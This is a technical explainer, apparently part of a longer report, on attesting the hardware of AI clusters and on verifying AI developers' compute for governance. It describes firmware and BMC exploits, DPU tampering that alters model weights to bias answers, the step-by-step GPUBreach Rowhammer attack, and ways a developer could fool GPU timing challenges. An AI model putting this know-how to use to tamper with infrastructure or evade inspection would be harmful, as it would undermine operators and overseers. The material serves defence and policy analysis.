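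### Firmware flaws and reliance on the maker

Some firmware attacks don't require opening the server. In February 2025 Google's security researchers disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors checked new *microcode*, the updatable instructions inside the chip. The check relied on a weak hash, so someone with administrator rights on the host could load microcode that AMD had not approved. That undermined SEV-SNP, which is meant to protect virtual machines from such a person. AMD released a fix and let verifiers confirm through the attestation report that a machine had it.

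A flaw can also affect keys whose generation attestation does not check. Sardar and colleagues cite CVE-2025-62626, in which some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poorly random numbers while signalling success. A virtual machine that used those numbers to make its TLS key might get a predictable one. The signed report would still contain the key's hash, because the hardware does not examine how the virtual machine made the key. Sardar and colleagues note in the draft that this does not show a compromise of the separate random number generator inside AMD's security processor, or of any particular attested TLS product.

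Firmware flaws have a better remedy than interposers do. Because the key that signs SEV-SNP reports is specific to the firmware version, a verifier can refuse reports from the old version after an update. Google similarly seals its credentials to a minimum version of Titan's firmware. The operator must first install the update on every server, and cloud customers must wait for their provider to do so. A physical attacker, by contrast, can repeat the extraction after each update.

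The verifier also relies on the chipmaker to certify only keys that exist inside its chips. Anyone who gained control of the maker's certificate keys, or a government that compelled the maker to cooperate, could have a key on an ordinary laptop certified, and evidence signed with that key would pass every check. Outsiders can inspect open root-of-trust designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, but they cannot easily confirm that a finished chip matches the design.

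MITRE's draft framework treats the chip's own certificates, a service run by the chipmaker and a service run by the cloud provider as three types of *trust anchor*. A relying party that uses either service also trusts that service's operator to judge the evidence honestly. All three anchors depend on the chipmaker, so choosing an anchor can reduce the number of trusted parties but cannot remove the need to trust the chipmaker.

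### An owner checking its own fleet

A company that attests its own servers can answer most of these objections. It knows which keys belong to which machines, so it can reject a relay from a stranger's computer or a signature made with a key stolen elsewhere. Its servers are in buildings it controls or has chosen, and an intruder is likely to be remote and unable to attach an interposer. The remaining risks are dishonest technicians, hardware altered before delivery, and firmware flaws that the company has not yet patched.

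Keylime's guide relies on the BMC to load authentic firmware on physical servers, but warns that a virtual machine receives its firmware from whoever runs the host. A company that rents virtual machines therefore cannot draw the same conclusions about them as it would about its own hardware.

The free-software campaigner Richard Stallman raised a different objection in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, arguing that trusted computing would make computers obey their makers and software companies instead of their users. Remote attestation makes this possible because a service can refuse any machine whose software it has not approved, even if the owner changed that software for a good reason, such as removing a program that spies on them. If a few companies decide which measurements are acceptable, they can decide what everyone else may run.

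In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called *owner override*, which would let a machine's owner instruct the chip to attest to any state the owner chose, true or not. This would restore the owner's control over the machine, but it would make attestation useless to anyone who doesn't already trust the owner, such as a cloud customer trying to verify a provider's servers.

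An AI company can hold most of the keys for its own fleet without an override. It can install its own Secure Boot keys, enrol its own attestation keys, run the verifier, write the policy, and sign the PolicyAuthorize statements that unlock disks after an update. Open-source software such as Keylime does this without an outside service. The company decides which kernel is acceptable, and nobody else can lock it out by withdrawing approval.

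This reply is limited because the chipmaker still signs the processor's firmware and certifies the TPM's endorsement key. It also does not cover enclaves that protect somebody else's data, because their purpose is to take control away from the machine's owner. Stallman's description is accurate when a model developer refuses to release its weights to a server whose owner has changed the virtual machine. Whether that is objectionable depends on whether the owner agreed to the arrangement and could have bought the service elsewhere.

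### A customer checking a cloud

A cloud customer doesn't control the building and seldom knows which machine will run its job. Confidential computing protects this customer best against other tenants, intruders in the host's kernel, and remote administrators, because none of them can easily attach a device to a memory module. It gives weaker protection against the provider's own technicians, and weaker still against a provider that intends to deceive the customer or is ordered by a court to cooperate.

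A conventional provider has a reputation to lose and staff who watch one another. Manifold Labs' network lacks these checks because anonymous owners supply its servers. An owner can keep a server at home for months, control all its software and buy an interposer for less than the price of one GPU. Binding a virtual machine to an internet address does not protect against a tap on that machine's memory.

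Customers can also end up trusting the provider without noticing. Some confidential virtual machines have a *virtual TPM*, which is software that imitates the chip. *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) uses Microsoft Azure as an example and raises the questions of who owns the seed that generates the virtual TPM's endorsement key and who signs that key. If the provider does both, the virtual TPM's quotes show what the provider is willing to certify. Spina and colleagues' disclosure of trust anchors would require a provider to state this before the customer relied on the virtual TPM.

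Carina Hilt, a spokesperson for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, told The Register that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements for digital sovereignty, and mentioned dependence on other services such as identity and key management. A European ministry that keeps its data encrypted in an American company's cloud may still depend on that company to manage the keys and on American chipmakers to certify the hardware.

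A customer can reduce these risks by checking the certificates itself, keeping the key broker outside the provider's control, refusing old firmware, and asking the provider for a signed list of chip identifiers. Each step makes deception harder, but none of them shows that nobody has opened the server.

### A government inspecting a developer

Signed reports are hardest to trust when an inspector is checking an AI developer's claims, because the developer owns the hardware. It can open its servers, take as long as it likes, and easily afford a $1,000 interposer. It could extract a key from one of its chips and use it to sign a false report that a server ran an approved safety test. Intel and AMD exclude this attack from their threat models, so the inspector cannot rely on their assurances.

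Ansari reviewed the AI rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that they relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Ansari classified 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. Billing records from cloud providers are usable now. Programs that recognise AI training from power use and network traffic are also usable now if the operator cooperates. They identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Facility power meters can reveal a large cluster but cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and no published study gives their false alarm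 rate.

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. They include cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and meters inside the chip that count its operations. Ansari compares three designs for such meters:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which stops working when its allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks have no common protective enclosure.
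- A separate *guarantee processor* in a tamper-proof enclosure, through which all the chip's instructions and data pass. It is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published its effect on speed.
- The performance counters already in NVIDIA's chips. These are the cheapest option and the weakest, because the makers designed them for debugging and firmware can reach them.

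Nobody has a working prototype of an on-chip meter for governance. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to enter service, or 5.5 to eight years in total. The concentration of chip manufacturing that makes requirements for such meters enforceable may not last that long.

Ansari proposes dealing with physical attackers by lowering the standard from tamper-proof to *tamper-evident*. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals, cameras and visits so that opening nuclear equipment is likely to leave a trace, rather than trying to make it impossible to open. An inspector could similarly seal a sample of servers, check the seals without warning, and treat a broken seal as grounds for a full inspection. This would make tapping memory risky for the developer without requiring Intel or AMD to prevent it, but inspectors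 would need access to the site.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) studied what an inspector could learn without trusting any hardware key. In their hardest case, they assumed that the host and the GPU's firmware might both give false information. They tested four kinds of puzzle that a remote challenger can send to a GPU. Three keep parts of the GPU busy with hashing, matrix multiplication or long sequential calculations. Other work on the GPU delays the answers, so a slow reply suggests the GPU is doing something else.

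The fourth puzzle tests memory. The challenger first fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data that cannot be compressed. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it sends a nonce and asks for a result that depends on the nonce and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower link. The added delay is roughly:

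ΔT ≈ S / B

S is the amount of data the GPU must fetch, and B is the speed of the link. On an H100 with 60 GB of challenge data, Monfared and colleagues measured a gap of more than 350 milliseconds across 550 tests. This is about 700 times the half-millisecond gap that Jakobsson's timing check depended on, so ordinary network delays would not hide it. When they ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same GPU, part of the challenge data no longer fit and the answers slowed visibly.

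In ten-minute runs, the memory test had little effect on power use or on the speed of a model that still fitted in memory beside the test data, but it occupied most of the H100's 80 GB. The puzzles that ran continuously drew noticeably more power, and the hashing and sequential ones also slowed the model. An inspector could therefore use the memory test to confirm that a GPU declared idle is not running a large model, but not to monitor a GPU that is legitimately running one.

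The experiments show that the two conditions are easy to tell apart, but they don't show that a cheat would fail. The researchers created the slow case themselves by placing the data in main memory. They set no formal threshold, report no rates of false alarms or missed violations, and say the method gives statistical evidence, not cryptographic proof.

Relays are a problem here too. To detect outsourcing, the group suggests a fingerprint based on the tiny rounding errors that each model of GPU makes. The fingerprint can distinguish an H100 from an older type but not one H100 from another, and the researchers accept outsourcing to an identical GPU in their threat model. A developer with thousands of H100s could keep one loaded with the challenge data and use it to answer challenges sent to busy ones. As with Jakobsson's check, forwarding the nonce would add too little delay to notice. The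 inspector could prevent this by challenging every declared GPU at once, provided that the developer had no undeclared ones. Disconnecting a server from the network during the test would also work, but someone would have to do it on site.

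## What it takes to attest a whole AI cluster

An operator that attests its own servers can reject most relays and stolen keys, but it has to repeat the work on every machine and after every update. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 eight-GPU nodes. If each node has the 21 kinds of separately versioned firmware that NVIDIA lists for the DGX B300, the operator has 26,250 entries to track, not counting kernels and container images. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what attackers can achieve through those parts and what the operator loses whenever a healthy node fails a check.

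### Parts that can sign for themselves

A TPM quote mainly covers what the CPUs ran at start-up. Most other components load firmware from their own storage, and the BIOS measures little of it. A verifier can check such a component only if something in or next to it measures its firmware and signs the result.

| Part | What an intruder there could do | Signed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Change everything that loads later | TPM quote |
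| GPUs | Read or alter weights in GPU memory | Each Hopper or Blackwell GPU signs its own report |
| Network processor | Read traffic and, on many servers, the host's memory | NVIDIA's BlueField cards sign measurements |
| Ordinary network card | Much the same | Some models |
| The server's BMC | Install firmware, change start-up settings | Only if the maker fitted a separate root of trust for it |
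| Drives | Return altered files | Depends on the model |
| Power supplies | Cut the power | Depends on the model |

A buyer can settle the uncertain rows only by asking the manufacturer, preferably before ordering 1,250 servers.

The parts that can sign mostly use the *Security Protocol and Data Model* (SPDM), an industry standard that lets one component ask another for its certificates and signed measurements. BlueField is NVIDIA's line of network processors, also called *data processing units* (DPUs), and each card has a BMC of its own. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* documents how a verifier questions the card through that BMC, using Redfish, a web interface for managing servers:

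1. The verifier asks the BMC which parts can attest. A BlueField card has two. One root of trust holds measurements of the card's Arm processors and network hardware, and the other holds measurements of the card's BMC.
2. The verifier downloads the certificate chain for the part it wants to check.
3. It generates a 32-byte nonce and requests signed measurements. It can name particular measurements or leave the choice out, in which case it gets them all.
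4. The BMC starts a background task and returns its number, and the verifier checks back until the task has finished.
5. The verifier downloads the measurements with their signature, checks them against the certificate chain and the nonce, and compares them with NVIDIA's reference values.

The BMC carries the messages but does not hold the signing keys. An intruder who controls it can therefore block the exchange, but can't forge the result without breaking into a root of trust. The BMC also records every request for measurements in its event log, so an operator can see when each one was made.

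BlueField supports only one certificate slot, which holds NVIDIA's chain. As with TPMs, a valid signature shows only that the card is genuine, so the operator has to record each card's certificate at delivery to rule out relays. The documentation's sample commands log in as the BMC's root user without checking the BMC's web certificate, so a script that copied them could send the root password to an impostor on the management network.

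### From the BMC to the host

NVIDIA's security researchers studied what an intruder could do with a BMC. They reverse-engineered firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) supplies to many server makers, found 18 vulnerabilities, and wrote nine working exploits for them (NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*).

Some of the flaws were elementary. At login, the BMC compared the username with the stored username one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so the response time revealed how many characters were right. With a valid username, the researchers could use a flaw public since 2013 to obtain a hash of the password and guess the password offline. An attacker could exploit another flaw without logging in, because the BMC copied login requests into a fixed-size space in memory without checking their length. An oversized request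 could overwrite a nearby instruction address and run the attacker's code.

From the BMC, the team opened the remote console, changed the bootloader's settings and got a command line on the host's operating system without a password for it. The host's disk was unencrypted. The BMC could also write directly to the chip that stores the host's firmware settings, which let the team turn off Secure Boot.

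Measured boot would have helped. Turning off Secure Boot changes PCR 7, and bootloaders commonly record their settings in another register, so a verifier whose policy covers both registers would have seen the changes in the next quote. The TPM would also have refused to release a disk key sealed to those registers. But on many servers the same storage chip also holds the code that makes the first measurement. An intruder who replaced that code could falsify every later measurement, unless the processor or a separate chip checks the code first. The researchers changed only settings, so their test does not show whether that check would have caught replaced code.

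AMI has patched the flaws. NVIDIA had reason to be frank about them because its own servers use BMCs from outside suppliers. It mostly gives ordinary advice, such as keeping BMCs on an isolated network, patching them, and watching for changes in firmware and logins. Following this advice removes the easiest route of attack and doesn't require attestation.

Patching does less for a server that an intruder has already altered. In January Binarly, which sells firmware security tools, announced a talk on two flaws in Supermicro's BMCs that let an attacker install malicious firmware. It warned that such firmware can survive the usual wipe between customers. A cloud company that rents out whole machines would then give the next customer a compromised server. A signed measurement of the BMC's firmware, made by something other than the BMC, is a direct way to detect the malicious firmware.

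### Altered weights behind matching hashes

On October 29, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration, made with NVIDIA, in which an attacker changed a model's answers by changing the machine it ran on. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the compromise as "outside the visibility of traditional security controls".

The researchers remotely tampered with a model's weights and greatly raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. On the tampered hardware, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attacker generally needs access to a network that reaches the DPU or the BMC, and certain protections must be off. From the DPU, the attacker can then read and change the host's memory in under a minute, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers,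 research shows*, which carried CNN's report.

Wrong answers about chest pain might prompt a complaint, but a small bias in a model that writes software would be harder to notice because most of the model's code would still be fine. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's warning that a change could push a model towards weaker certificate checks or an unsafe software library.

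Eclypsium has a commercial interest, since its *AI Infrastructure* promotes its products to operators who need to show that their hardware hasn't been compromised. NVIDIA said that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two outside experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible. One of them, the hardware security instructor Joe FitzPatrick, described the attacks as fundamentally the same as any other attack by *direct memory access*, in which a device reads and writes the host's memory without going through the main processors. His description supports NVIDIA's point that the attacks aren't new, but it also means that the method doesn't depend on a rare flaw.

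The usual defence is the *IOMMU*, hardware that restricts which parts of memory each device can reach. If it is off, the DPU could rewrite the weights in the host's memory while the host still passes every boot check described so far. The host would pass because the TPM holds the hash of the approved kernel, that kernel is still running, and the weights matched their hash when the program loaded them.

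Boot logs often include the kernel's startup options, so an attestation policy may also be able to refuse a node whose options switch off the IOMMU. A confidential virtual machine should stop the attack, because it blocks outside devices from its memory by default. A signed measurement may reveal that someone has altered the DPU. In the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov presents a way around Secure Boot on the BlueField-3 and uses it to install malicious code that loads before the card's operating system. The card's signed measurements ought to expose such code if they cover the component it replaced, but they would look normal if the attacker had logged in to an unaltered DPU with a stolen password.

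An operator who uses the DPU to watch the host from outside has all the more reason to attest it.

### Faults in GPU memory

An attacker may not have to alter any firmware. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program reads the same rows very rapidly, charge can leak from neighboring rows and flip bits there. Researchers call this *Rowhammer*, and they knew it affected ordinary server memory for a decade before they showed it on GPUs.

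Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used Rowhammer to go from an ordinary GPU program to full control of the host. The target was the GPU's *page tables*, the maps that translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in GPU memory. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker's program fills GPU memory in a way that forces the driver to put new page tables next to the attacker's own data. A delay appears whenever the driver has to move data out to make room, which tells the attacker when a new table has arrived.
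2. The program reads the neighbouring rows rapidly until a bit flips in one of its page-table entries, which then points to the wrong place.
3. The program arranges for another of its page tables to occupy that place. It can now rewrite its own map, and so read and write all of the GPU's memory.
4. It has the GPU write false data into buffers that belong to the GPU driver on the host. The driver trusts these buffers, and the false data makes it write outside its own memory, inside the Linux kernel.

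The fourth step works with the IOMMU on, because the GPU legitimately needs access to those buffers. The group used its control of GPU memory to copy a language model's weights and secret encryption keys. They also cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero by changing one branch in one of NVIDIA's math libraries.

They ran the attack on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction switched off. Two cloud providers they looked at offered such cards with error correction off by default, probably because it can slow the GPU by up to 10% and takes about 6% of its memory. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reported on two teams that took full control of a host through the GPU in other attacks published this year. Those attacks also required the IOMMU to be disabled, which he says is the default BIOS setting.

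NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence. It adds check bits to each small block of memory so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit and detect two. This was enough against earlier attacks because they caused so few flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hammers the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in defences. It caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the first GPU attack.

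With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker could use the errors to keep a node out of service. The GPU also keeps running for about ten milliseconds after an error is detected, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted value during that time. The researchers gained higher privileges this way with error correction on.

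These results already apply to clusters built from workstation cards, but they do not carry over directly to the eight-GPU server. All the cards in the *GPUThor* tests use GDDR6 memory, whereas the H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory. Lin and colleagues wrote in *GPUBreach* that nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, but that NVIDIA's security notice suggests the H100 and B200 generations may be affected.

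Attestation at boot would not detect the attack, since the firmware and driver it measures are the approved ones throughout. Ordinary health monitoring has a better chance. Each time the GPU repairs a flipped bit, it increments a counter that any program on the node can read, and an attack that causes thousands of flips should make that counter jump. Host software reports the count without a signature, but the attacker doesn't control the host until the attack succeeds.

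That chance depends on the monitor still running. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, the NVIDIA program that publishes GPU temperatures, loads and errors. An outsider who could reach the program over the network could crash it by sending enough requests to exhaust its memory. The security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers with the program open to the internet, reporting on over 12,000 GPUs. About a quarter of those servers had the debugging pages that made the crash possible. The flaw does little harm to an operator who keeps the program off public networks and investigates missing readings.

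### 1,250 nodes, one check a minute

The figures in this part are illustrative. Suppose 0.1% of good nodes wrongly fail any one round of checks, because a message times out or an approved hash is missing from a list. The chance that at least one of the 1,250 nodes fails is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁵⁰ ≈ 71%

The average is 1.25 false failures per round. At one check every 60 seconds, the interval that MITRE's draft recommends, the verifier receives:

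1,250 / 60 ≈ 21 quotes a second

That load is small, because a single processor core can check far more signatures and each TPM signs only once a minute. Even if every node added reports from eight GPUs and ten network cards, the verifier would receive about 400 signed statements a second. A few machines could handle those statements and the logs that come with them.

The false failures are a bigger burden. At 1.25 per round and 1,440 rounds a day, the operator gets 1,800 false alarms a day. If intruders take over one node a month, staff will see that alarm among about 54,000 false ones. Checking more parts makes this worse if each part has its own 0.1% error rate. If each node has 19 signed statements and fails when any one of them fails, about 1.9% of good nodes, or 23 or 24 machines, fail each round.

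A node that fails during a training run can stop all the others, and the job then has to restart from its last saved state. Suppose the operator acts only when a node fails twice in a row. If the failures are independent, the expected number of wrongly removed nodes per day is:

1,250 × 1,440 × 0.001² = 1.8

If each restart takes ten minutes, a job that uses the whole cluster loses 18 minutes a day, or 1.25% of its time. Requiring three failures in a row cuts wrong removals to about one every 18 months, but gives an intruder two more minutes than acting on the first failure would.

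The independence assumption is reasonable for lost messages and overloaded verifiers, but not for a wrong reference value, which makes the same nodes fail in every round until someone corrects the list. No retry rule helps with that, so preventing mass false failures depends on the operator handling updates carefully.

### Updating reference values without stopping the cluster

NVIDIA publishes its TPM reference values in CoMID, a standard format that a verifier can load directly, but the operator has to supply the values for its own kernels and container images.

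A kernel update could go as follows. The build team produces the new kernel image, computes its hashes and signs the list. An engineer starts one spare node with the image and compares the node's log with the list to catch any missing hashes before the rollout. The operator then adds the new hashes to the policy beside the old ones and *drains* a first batch of nodes. This means the scheduler gives them no new jobs and waits for the current ones to finish or save their progress. Each drained node installs the kernel, restarts, passes attestation and returns to service. Once the last batch is done, the operator deletes the old hashes.

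Updating 1,250 nodes in two-hour batches of 25 takes just over four days. An operator as slow as the median organisation in Verizon's data would accept both kernels for six weeks. During that time, a node that an intruder had rolled back to the old kernel would still pass attestation, unless the verifier recorded the last version each node ran and rejected anything older.

Firmware updates work the same way but involve more versions. If each of 21 firmware entries can be either the old or the new version, a node can be in any of 2²¹ states, more than two million. A policy that lists whole-node states is therefore impractical, but one that checks each entry separately needs only 42 values.

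When a training run occupies the whole cluster for weeks, no batch of nodes is idle enough to drain. The operator can wait for a planned pause, or keep spare nodes and swap them in when the job saves its progress. A reserve of 25 nodes is 2% of the cluster, or 200 idle GPUs. Large clusters need some spares anyway to replace failed hardware, so the full expense should not be attributed to attestation.

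### From logging to refusal

Few operators could safely refuse nodes on the first day, because they don't yet know how often sound nodes fail attestation. A gradual policy can start by only recording every verdict. Later, the verifier alerts staff to failures, then refuses new jobs to a failed node while its current job continues, and at the strictest stage immediately withdraws the node's certificate and keys.

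The operator can move some checks from logging to refusal sooner than others. An unknown TPM key or a node with Secure Boot off almost never has an innocent explanation in a cluster that one company configures, so the operator could refuse these from the start. An unrecognised driver hash is often just a missing entry in the reference list, so that check should stay in logging for longer.

It makes more sense to stay at the logging stage until the cluster has been through at least one firmware update and one kernel update without surprises than to stop after a fixed number of clean checks. Statisticians' *rule of three* holds that if N independent trials produce no failure, the true rate is probably below 3/N, with 95% confidence. To keep the chance of any false failure in a round of 1,250 nodes under 1%, the rate for each node has to be below about eight in a million, which takes some 375,000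 clean checks to demonstrate. A cluster that checks every node once a minute collects them in five hours. But these are hardly independent trials, because a node that nobody has changed will return the same result every time, and the failures that matter come with updates.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the verifier fails. If credentials last 10 to 15 minutes, as Spina and colleagues recommend, a longer outage locks out every node. Longer-lasting credentials can survive the outage but also give an intruder more time. Running several verifiers in separate places makes a full outage less likely, and an emergency override that requires two people and leaves a permanent record handles most of the remaining outages.

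Many clusters may be better off enforcing attestation strictly when a node starts, before each new job, and whenever a node requests model weights, and only raising alarms when checks fail at other times. Wrongly refusing a node at one of those three points delays only that node, but doing so in the middle of a training run stops 1,250 nodes.

### Who attests

Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, in *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, reviewed 110 peer-reviewed publications from 2020 to 2025. They write that the use of hardware-backed attestation in zero-trust systems "remains limited", though they consider it stronger than self-reported health data. This is a starting premise of their review and an informed judgement, since they did not count deployments, and it is not specific to AI clusters. One reviewer did all the screening, and apart from IETF standards documents the review leaves out industry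 reports, where evidence of deployment would be more likely to appear.

Much of the recent work on scale that Wegscheider and colleagues review deals with swarms of small devices. In one scheme, devices encode their status in a compact shared structure from which a verifier can estimate what proportion of them are compromised. But the owner of 1,250 servers needs to know which one failed, and can collect a separate quote from each. Another design, MATEE, is more useful here because it builds one chain of trust on a TPM and another on Intel's SGX, so an attacker has to break both. Wegscheider and colleagues also list gaps in support for mixed hardware and in connecting attestation results to the systems that control access. An AI operator with several generations of servers would run into both gaps.

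Some large companies attest at scale. Google attests its production machines, and Apple and Meta attest the servers that handle users' private requests, where a customer can refuse to connect. In a training cluster, the company that would do the checking also owns the machines and loses money when one fails, so the pressure to attest has to come from inside the company or from a regulator. CNN asked Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models run on NVIDIA chips, about Eclypsium's demonstration, but its report includes no reply from either.
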